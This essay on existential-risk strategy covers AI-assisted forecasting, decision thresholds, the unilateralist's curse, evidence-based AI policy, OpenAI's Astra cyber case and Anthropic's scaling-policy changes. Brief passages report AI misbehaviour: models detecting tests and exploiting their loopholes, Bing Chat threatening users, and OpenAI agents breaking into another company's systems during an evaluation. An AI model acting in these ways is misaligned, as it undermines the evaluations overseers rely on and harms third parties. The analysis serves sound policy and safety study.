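Companies will build many of these tools eventually, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up the most useful ones by collecting training data, designing performance tests, directing computing power towards them and removing obstacles to their use. Getting a protective tool even a few months sooner might matter if it then arrives before the danger it protects against. They suggest, without showing a calculation for either figure, that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on this and that more than half might do so later.

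If they are right, strategy research could change a lot. One tool they imagine would trace the effects of each new piece of information through a database and flag any part of the strategy that might need rethinking. The maps by Aird, by Cottier and Shah, and by the MTAIR team all needed this kind of maintenance, but people had little time for it.

They also point out that people who can have something done cheaply later are free to work on other things now. The genetics of small populations after a collapse might be a good question to postpone. But people need to decide what the cheap labour should do before it arrives, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend investing more in strategy and prioritisation now. Donors similarly have to choose between spending money now and saving it. Forethought's *Follow our research* page lists a podcast episode from July 2026 about whether large donors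 should save for the intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three possible tools in more detail. The first would turn an ordinary question about the future into precise ones and estimate the probability of each answer. The second would analyse public information to work out what powerful people and organisations are doing, and why. The third would automate scenario planning, which now usually takes workshops and a lot of expert time. A user would describe a situation and a proposed action. The system would fill in the details, identify the main actors and simulate what happens next, with AI playing each actor and an AI "game master" judging the results. It would repeat this hundreds of times, then report how often each outcome occurred and where a small change could have had a large effect.

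Forethought says a basic version is already feasible, but it is hard to know whether to believe the results. Nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects everything that follows. Running the scenario more times doesn't remove that bias. If the true chance of a war is 20% but the game master's bias raises the simulated chance to 35%, 400 runs will give an answer within about five points of 35%.

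Forecasting tools are easier to improve because researchers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters, though other reviews still rank professionals higher. Forethought also acknowledges that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. People might trust the tools too much, and the richest users might buy the best ones and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

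### Can anyone check the answers?

AI is likely to improve fastest at work that people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith contrasts ordinary science with conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where people must rely on "just thinking about it". He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress in those fields. Much strategy research is also conceptual. In the essay's LessWrong discussion, he agreed that companies would have a commercial reason to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science requires it too. But strategists often can't test a new concept with an experiment, as scientists can.

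Even in science, checking ideas may become the slowest part of research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. An organisation that could generate many strategy papers quickly would still have to decide which ones to believe.

Foresight professionals seem to have similar doubts. The 167 experts from 55 countries surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive work, and many questioned the quality of its output and its ability to go beyond existing knowledge. Only a few teams have built AI into the whole foresight process, according to the Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025). The surveyed experts have some incentive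 to see their own judgement as hard to replace, and AI has improved since they answered.

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* makes a reasonable case for the other side. It points out that top forecasters and the writers this community trusts most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, which AI could plausibly imitate. But if Daniel was right, reasoning from public information is the kind of strategy research with the least left to discover. Cheap AI labour might then help more with his easy wins, such as gathering data and summarising history, than with finding the next crucial consideration. An AI system could do more inside an organisation that was willing to share its records.

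*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay in the journal *Strategy Science*, distinguishes what AI can do from how much discretion an organisation gives it. A foundation could let AI search for overlooked arguments but not divide the budget. The essay argues that adoption will depend on verification and governance as well as ability.

In March 2026, David Demitri Africa projected the length of tasks AI could complete by itself. In his moderate case, AI manages tasks of about a week by mid-2027, which would be enough to automate open-ended machine learning experiments but not a full research cycle. In his aggressive case, where task length doubles about every 90 days, researchers are by then managing mostly or entirely AI systems. In either case, AI might speed up the development of dangerous technology before it can be trusted with strategy.

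People may also find it harder to use good advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, reports on a workshop about AI doing more of the research on AI. Human oversight would probably decline, and faster progress would make it harder for people to notice and understand what was happening and to intervene. *AI as Strategist* (2026) describes experiments suggesting that AI agents could make dozens of strategic moves a day, and that even models aware of the danger can be drawn into a spiral towards conflict. Faster analysis helps little if a government takes a month to read it. Tools that help officials understand a few important choices could therefore be more useful than tools that produce more options.

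Researchers could test some of this now. Forethought suggests trying out scenario planning methods on language models whose training data end at a past date. This approach could also show whether AI can find crucial considerations. A researcher could take a model trained on nothing published after 2021, give it the simple model of risk that Thorstad started from, and ask what follows. If it soon reached Thorstad's conclusion, that would be encouraging. If the point appeared 400th in a list of 500, someone would still have to pick it out, which might take nearly as much judgement as thinking of it.

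## How confident must one be before acting on a map?

Research can improve a map, but someone eventually has to decide whether to act on it, usually while it could still be wrong. How confident they need to be depends on how much good the action would do if the map is right and how much harm it would do if the map is wrong.

Take a foundation whose map implies that a strict licensing law for some dangerous technology would lower existential risk. (The foundation and its numbers are only an illustration.) If the map is right, getting the law passed would gain 100 units of value. If it is wrong, the law would drive the work to countries with weaker safety rules and do 300 units of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the map is right, *B* the benefit and *H* the harm. The expected value of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is better than doing nothing only when

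*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

For the licensing law, this threshold is 300/400, or 75%. If the foundation is 70% confident, acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. The foundation shouldn't push for the law yet, even though it thinks the law is more than twice as likely to help as to harm.

No single standard of proof would work for every action. Suppose an official acts only when at least 95% confident that a measure will do good. They will turn down a measure with a 50% chance of gaining 100 units and a 50% chance of losing 10, which gains 45 on average. But they will accept one with a 96% chance of gaining 100 and a 4% chance of losing 3,000, which loses 24 on average.

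The threshold also rises if the alternative is better than doing nothing. If the foundation could reliably gain 30 units by spending the same money on another project, it would need to be 82.5% confident in the law. Three undiscovered considerations, each with a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, would reduce complete confidence to about 61%, which is enough only if the harm is at most about one and a half times the benefit. The rule also needs a single number for *p*, so a foundation that can only put its confidence somewhere between 60% and 85% can't use it to decide.

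### What a study is worth

The foundation could pay for a study before deciding. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the map is right or wrong. There is a 56% chance that the map is right and the study supports it (0.7 × 0.8), and a 6% chance that the map is wrong and the study supports it anyway (0.3 × 0.2). In the remaining 38% of cases, the study goes against the law and the foundation leaves it alone. The expected value of waiting for the study and following its advice is

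0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 300 = 38

Without the study, the foundation would do nothing and gain nothing, so it should be willing to pay up to 38 units for the study. A favourable result would raise its confidence from 70% to about 90%, well above the threshold, while an unfavourable one would lower it to 37%.

Waiting for the study can also reduce the benefit. If the delay removes a fraction *d* of the benefit but leaves the harm unchanged, the study is worth 56(1 − *d*) − 18. This stays positive until the delay has removed about 68% of the benefit. If the benefit shrinks by a fifth every year, the foundation can wait about five years for the result. If the benefit halves every year, the limit is about 20 months.

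The table shows how this changes with the foundation's initial confidence. The last column gives the largest share of the benefit that delay can destroy while waiting is still worthwhile.

| Initial confidence | Value of the best choice now | Value of waiting, if delay costs nothing | Largest tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 50% |
| 70% | 0 | 38 | 68% |
| 75% | 0 | 45 | 75% |
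| 80% | 20 | 52 | 50% |
| 90% | 60 | 66 | 8% |
| 95% | 80 | 80 | None |

A foundation can be confident enough to act and still do better to wait. At 80% confidence, pushing for the law now is worth 20, but waiting for the study is worth 52. At 95%, the foundation would go ahead even after an unfavourable result, so the study is worth nothing to its decision. The study would still reduce the foundation's uncertainty, which is what the Forecasting Research Institute's score for a question measures.

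All of this depends on knowing how accurate the study is. At 70% confidence, a study that is right with probability *x* is worth 160*x* − 90. A perfect study would be worth 70, one that is right 60% of the time only 6, and one that is right 55% of the time nothing. Nobody knows how accurate strategy research is, because so few of its conclusions have been clearly tested. When Muehlhauser found few goals he could be confident about and funded research and training instead, he was betting that the answers would be accurate enough, and come soon enough, to improve later grants.

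### Choices that close off other choices

Waiting is attractive partly because the licensing law does permanent harm if the map is wrong. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the same problem with land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody is sure how valuable it would be to preserve it. A society that preserves the land now can still develop it later, but one that develops it can't get the wilderness back. If people will learn more in the meantime, preservation has extra value that an analysis ignoring this learning would leave out. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

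Economists call the extra credit quasi-option value. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. If no new evidence is coming, delay has no quasi-option value, even when the choice is permanent.

Suppose the foundation is 80% confident and waiting for the study would destroy a fifth of the benefit. Acting now is worth 20. Waiting and acting regardless of the study's result is worth 4, and waiting and following the study is worth about 39. An analyst who forgot about the study would compare 20 with 4 and recommend acting immediately. That analyst undervalues waiting by about 35 units, which is the quasi-option value.

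The foundation's actual gain from postponing the decision is smaller, at 19 units, because it gives up the 20 it could have had by acting now. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value measures the first of these quantities, while the option value that investment economists take from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measures the second. A funder deciding whether to wait needs the second number. Adding the 35 to the 39 would count the same learning twice.

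These calculations don't always favour waiting. If a government limits a pollutant that turns out to be harmless, it can lift the limit, but if it does nothing and the pollutant ruins an ecosystem, the damage may be permanent. Extinction is the extreme case. Spending can be irreversible too, and the OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which owners can't easily convert to other uses. A foundation gives up some options when it builds a specialised laboratory, but it also loses options if it lets a preventable catastrophe happen while it studies the problem.

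The foundation might also be able to try the law on a small scale. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions change when development can happen by degrees instead of all at once. A one-year licensing trial in one province, at a tenth of the scale, would gain 10 units if the map is right and lose 30 if it is wrong. At 70% confidence, the trial's direct expected effect is −2 units. But if it is as informative as the study, the information is worth 38, so the foundation should support it.

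This works only if the trial limits the harm as well as the benefit. If the province's laboratories moved abroad permanently and took the rest of the industry with them, the trial could do the full 300 units of harm and would have an expected value of −83. The trial also has to test what the decision depends on. A pilot of a university programme in AI policy can show whether students apply and finish, but not whether their later work makes a catastrophe less likely.

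A law that expires after two years unless parliament renews it might limit the harm to 30 units. The confidence threshold would then fall from 75% to 23%. But this assumes parliament would let a bad law expire, and companies that had already paid for licences might lobby for its renewal to keep competitors out.

### When anyone could act alone

So far, the foundation's decision has settled whether the law passes. Now suppose several foundations could each get it passed alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning people in this position will act too often. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth releases the particles, which affects the whole world.

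The most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and it tends to be too high. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues model this with *N* agents who all want to do good. Each estimates the value of an initiative with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *q* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

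1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

In the model, each agent's estimate of an action's value has an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of mistakenly going ahead. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. None of the agents is selfish, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

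Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. They became the country's most reviled pest and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the illustration, suppose each foundation is 70% confident, pays for its own independent study and pushes for the law if the result is favourable. A favourable result raises a foundation's confidence to about 90%. This policy is worth 38 with one foundation, as before, 35 with two, about 9 with five and about −1 with seven. Seven foundations would therefore do worse on average than if none could act, even though each pushes for the law only when its confidence seems more than high enough.

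They could do much better by sharing their results. If five foundations pool their studies and act only when at least three are favourable, the expected value rises to about 61. When sharing is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent imagine that its decision is decisive, meaning that everyone else has decided against acting. With two foundations, one favourable study and one unfavourable study cancel out, so confidence returns to 70%, below the threshold.

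In the paper's example, good and bad initiatives are equally likely, and the agents' errors are about as large as the differences between initiatives. A lone agent should act if it estimates an initiative's value to be above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Judging only by its own evidence, a lone agent needs to be more than 50% confident that the initiative is good, while each of two agents needs about 65% confidence and each of four needs about 76%.

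The opposite mistake happens when any member of a group can block something. If the law could pass only when all five foundations got favourable results, this rule would be worth only about 23, because they would usually block a good law. Bostrom and colleagues include such vetoes in their principle, under which people should become less willing to act or obstruct alone. They also note that the problem is milder when others can undo the action, although the group may waste resources doing and undoing it.

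*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the problem mostly disappears if people take their own fallibility into account. That fits the advice to imagine casting the deciding vote, but it requires knowing roughly how many others could act and what evidence they have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the more serious objection that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right, and the model doesn't distinguish a consensus based on careful thought from one based on habit.

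The curse matters more for existential risk when people's errors are more independent. If all seven foundations rely on the same study, they will act together or not at all, and the expected value returns to 38. Organisations in this field read many of the same essays and sometimes share a funder, so the curse is probably weaker than it would be among unconnected organisations, but pooling their opinions also adds less information.

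### The dispute over evidence

Governments have been arguing about the same trade-off with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to those risks.

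The evidence is also much better for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence about harms from AI-generated media and about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks from AI systems that don't exist yet, researchers must rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Waiting doesn't always improve the evidence, because AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a study's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% while the foundation waited to commission it, its value would drop from 38 to 6.

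Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. They were responding to various people who wanted stronger proof before regulating AI, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but say the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the failure.

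A good safety record can be misleading too. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 39% of the time. Companies have also deliberately used uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965, a doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

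Biased evidence changes the foundation's calculation because a study may no longer be equally accurate whether the map is right or wrong. Suppose the industry withholds so much data that a study supports the licensing law only 30% of the time when the map is right, and 5% of the time when it is wrong. An unfavourable result should then lower the foundation's confidence from 70% to only 63%, not to 37%. A minister who treated that result as strong evidence against the law would be seriously mistaken.

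Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a requirement to report serious incidents concerns process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these help produce the missing evidence.

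They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's announcement of its revised safety policy.

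Documentation matters particularly because developers have reasons not to produce it. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible danger could later help someone sue them. If every company has to write down its risks, and courts can compare these records, careful companies are no longer at a disadvantage for keeping them.

In the illustration, a reporting rule that raised the study's accuracy from 80% to 90% would increase the study's value from 38 to 54. The rule would be worth having if its downsides came to less than 16 units, whatever the study found. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring companies to register their models practically negligible. That seems fair for a short form, but less so for an independent risk assessment of every major system. They reply that the biggest developers have already promised such assessments, but that doesn't show that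 smaller developers could afford them. Some also worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues point out that officials would still have to find the evidence persuasive.

The researchers on the other side are closer to this position than the dispute suggests. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues called the group's proposed milestones unworkably vague and criticised five of the 17 for not disclosing their ties to industry. But the threshold formula also implies a higher standard for policies that commit a government more heavily, as long as the commitment makes mistakes more harmful.

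In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group published an article in *Science* on how policy could speed up the production of evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they also want governments to help scientists reach a consensus, including about what is still uncertain. Both sides therefore support rules that generate evidence, and Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the 2026 report on AI safety. The two sides still disagree mainly about how long to postpone stricter rules while the evidence comes in. A consensus would help, but a government that waited for one could wait a long time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics and concerned participants had barely changed their views after eight weeks of organised debate.

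### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy from 2023. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

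OpenAI had only a few days of results, which it called preliminary. It still paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the safeguards the framework required.

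These steps were reasonable even if Astra was unlikely to be that dangerous. Suppose they would prevent 100 units of harm if it was, and waste five units of time and money if it wasn't. The probability of danger needed to justify them would then be just under 5%. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for precautions that take so little time and money and are easy to reverse, and OpenAI would have been right to take them even if later tests had cleared the model.

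OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded after later tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. One such result doesn't show how often a threshold that a developer "cannot rule out" turns out to have been met, and OpenAI assessed its own model.

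The case is also a less clear test of acting on low confidence than it seems. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have restricted the model on the preliminary evidence alone.

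Restrictions also burden other people. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, so many people who protect computer systems would have to wait. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. If such interruptions were common and lasted for years, the harm from unnecessary restrictions could be much larger than the few units assumed above.

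Releasing the model is a separate action with a much higher threshold. If a safe release would gain 100 units and a failure of the safeguards would lose 10,000, OpenAI would need to be over 99% confident in the safeguards. It judged them sufficient in the same post. In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to stop the requests Astra doesn't refuse. Astra also never tried to attack the surrounding systems in tests designed to tempt it to do so. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, the absence of attacks would suggest that the true rate of attempts is below about 3%, assuming the model behaved as it would outside a test.

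### A pledge that set its threshold in advance

Anthropic tried to set its thresholds years before it might need them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. People understood this as a pledge to pause if necessary, but version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge in February 2026.

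In the post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. When the situation changes faster than a study can be completed, the results may come too late to inform a decision.

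In May 2025, Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by adding the safeguards anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same that year when they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. So companies have acted on low confidence more than once when the safeguards were practical. The later levels of Anthropic's policy might have required much stronger safeguards, such as robust protection against misuse by governments, which Anthropic said would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone.

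A company's threshold for pausing also depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives this as the main reason for its new approach, because if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. As an invented example, a pause by every developer might gain 100 units if the danger is real and lose 20 if it isn't. A 17% chance of danger would be enough to justify that pause. A pause by one company might gain only 10 and lose 30, so it would need a 75% chance of danger. Evidence that justifies a joint pause might therefore not justify one company pausing alone.

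This resembles the unilateralist's curse. Any one company can go ahead with a release, so a pause works only if every company takes part, and the most optimistic developer largely decides how much risk everyone faces. Commercial pressure makes the problem worse than in the original model, in which everyone is trying to do good.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. People often set thresholds in advance to guard against later wishful thinking. But if the company also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, wishful thinking can affect that decision instead.

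They also point out that the pledge was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened this to cover cases where competitors were about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to think that honesty about a company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have shown governments that the company considered the danger serious, probably more credibly than a published report can.

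In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the policy change as a matter of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argues that the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. The two concerns are compatible, because abandoning a rigid rule can make people less willing to rely on the next one even if the rule was bad.

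Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to write a good threshold before the technology exists. Its original policy treated AI's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but in 2024 it decided that the levels of this ability it had first considered didn't justify those safeguards. It redefined its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, then revised it in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic acknowledged that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

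The current policy calls for a strong argument from developers that catastrophic risk is under control, instead of listing the exact controls in advance. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. It promises to delay if, for example, it has or will soon have a model that can automate the work of large research teams, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. A suspicion of danger was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards in 2025, but this promise to delay also depends on near-certainty about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell whether this condition is met, because developers keep much of their work secret.

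## What if no map can be good enough?

Some philosophers think people often have no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are good or bad. They call this cluelessness. If they are right, a foundation that puts its confidence in the licensing law between 60% and 85% may be unable to narrow this range to a single number, even with more work.

### Two kinds of ignorance

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), uses the example of helping an old lady across the road. The detour changes where both people are for the rest of their walks, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, whose descendants could include a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

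These effects don't fade with time or balance out. If an action had 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, their total would be about 80 units from zero on average. If the action were a kindness worth one unit, its overall effect would then be positive only slightly more than half the time.

But for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These possibilities cancel in expectation, leaving only the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless to anyone who acts on expected value.

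Greaves's reasoning requires a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Applying this principle to every case leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover has a single colour could give red a 50% chance, because the cover is either red or not red, or a 10% chance, because red is one of ten colours they listed. Greaves accepts that the principle is false as a general rule but thinks it is safe to use for exact counterparts, such as the two sides of a coin.

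With complex cluelessness, by contrast, a donor has no grounds to assume that the possible good and bad effects cancel out. For example, the Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets, and the usual estimates of its value count the young children who would otherwise have died. Saving these children may also change the size of the population, which could put more strain on natural resources or have large benefits. There are reasonable arguments on both sides, but they aren't symmetrical, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

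Bostrom's uncertainty about whether economic growth is good overall is of this kind. Greaves points out that many everyday decisions involve the same kind of uncertainty, such as whether to have children or give up caffeine. Most people make these decisions without much distress. She suggests that altruists may be taking their own discomfort too seriously, or that something other than conflicting reasons causes it.

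### When one number won't do

If the evidence doesn't favour any particular probability, a person could represent their belief with a set of probabilities instead. The licensing law gains 100 units if the map is right and loses 300 if it is wrong, so its expected value ranges from −60 at 60% confidence to +40 at 85%. The expected value changes sign at 75%, which is within that range, so the foundation can't rank the law against doing nothing.

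This differs from a tie, in which one extra unit of benefit would settle the choice. Here, adding ten units to the law's value only moves the range to between −50 and +50, which still doesn't settle it.

Greaves compares several rules for such cases. A permissive rule allows any action unless some alternative is better at every point in the range, so the foundation may either back the law or leave it alone. A strict rule allows an action only if no alternative is better at any point, which forbids both. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either is permitted. Greaves thinks the third rule comes closest to explaining why such choices feel so uncomfortable, whereas people happily pick at random between two equally good options.

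A range doesn't always prevent a decision. Suppose the foundation would lose nothing by waiting for the study that is right 80% of the time. Following the study would be worth 140*p* − 60, or between 24 and 59 units. That beats both acting now and doing nothing at every point in the range, so the foundation should wait. But this calculation works only if the foundation knows the study's accuracy. If the accuracy could be as low as 55%, following the study might lose 21 units, and the foundation would be undecided again.

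### Bed nets or a child's wish

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) applies the permissive rule, known as the maximality rule, to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to children with critical illnesses. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197, so the price of one wish would buy between two and ten such outcomes.

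Even so, Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bed nets. Studies disagree about whether saving children's lives increases the population, since parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population could damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, a change of one part in ten quadrillion matters at least as much as one life, and nobody knows whether a donation to either charity would raise or lower the risk by that much.

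If some reasonable probabilities favour the wish and others favour the nets, the maximality rule allows either. It can also allow an option that is never the best. Here is an example with invented values:

| Donation | If a larger population is good | If a larger population is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 12 | −10 |
| Family planning | −20 | 20 |
| A child's wish | 0 | 0 |

Whatever probability the donor gives to each column, either the nets or family planning will have a higher expected value than the wish, but neither beats the wish in both columns. So if the donor's probabilities range widely enough, the maximality rule permits all three. A slightly stricter rule, which permits only actions that are best on at least one reasonable probability, would exclude the wish.

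Mogensen claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to dismiss. He can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and he is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are correct. But he lacks a theory of decision-making that supports those rankings without understating how uncertain everyone is.

Mogensen doubts that organisations aiming for existential security escape this problem just because they are trying to improve the long-term future. Mogensen's reasons are that there is little good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims, and that nobody will be able to observe the results for a very long time.

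### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A set of probabilities still requires a list of possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the list is inadequate because people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter and can picture others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers very many different worlds, some much worse than others. He therefore evaluates an action using all the plausible ways of filling in the missing details, which usually gives a range of expected values.

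Suppose a project's known outcomes have a total probability of 70% and an average value of 20 units. The other 30% consists of outcomes nobody has thought of, whose average value could be anywhere from −100 to +100. The project's expected value is then between −16 and +44.

If further research reduced the unknown part to 10% and changed nothing else, the range would be from 8 to 28, and the project would be clearly worthwhile. But researchers might also discover that their decisions affect far more than they had realised, so that the remaining unknown outcomes could be worth from −1,000 to +1,000. The range would then widen to between −82 and +118, and the researchers would be less sure whether the project was good, even though they knew more than before.

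DiGiovanni thinks this has already happened to altruists several times, as they discovered effects on new scales and considerations that reversed their conclusions. He also doubts that researchers find a representative sample of possibilities, because they may be more likely to think of the ones that interest them. In the earlier model of undiscovered reversals, the present verdict kept some advantage as long as each new consideration had less than a 50% chance of reversing it, but in his view nobody has good grounds for assuming even that.

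*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a summary of his argument, says that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad is no reason to assume they cancel out, even if either seems just as possible. Discovering a new effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, and any balance will be lost. One reader suggested that people should then correct their estimates in the direction the discovery indicates. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions at once, so the overall correction is unclear.

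He concludes that no action is justifiably preferable to any other on the basis of its total consequences. He thinks people still have reasons to act, since they can value honesty and compassion. When another reader asked whether the problem was permanent, he said it was plausible that much more evidence and better concepts would make some comparisons possible, but that getting them seemed really hard.

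### Reasons to guess anyway

Greaves describes a sceptic who thinks rational people must always have definite probabilities, however they arrive at them. They can then use expected value to decide what to do. But a foundation that guesses 72% will calculate an expected value of −12 for the licensing law and reject it, while one that guesses 78% will calculate +12 and support it. If no one can defend one guess over the other, the decision is arbitrary, even though the precise numbers make that hard to see.

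Refusing to choose a single probability can also look irrational. Mogensen discusses a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if someone's probability for the claim ranges from 30% to 70%, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50. The maximality rule then lets them turn down both bets, one after the other, and end up with nothing.

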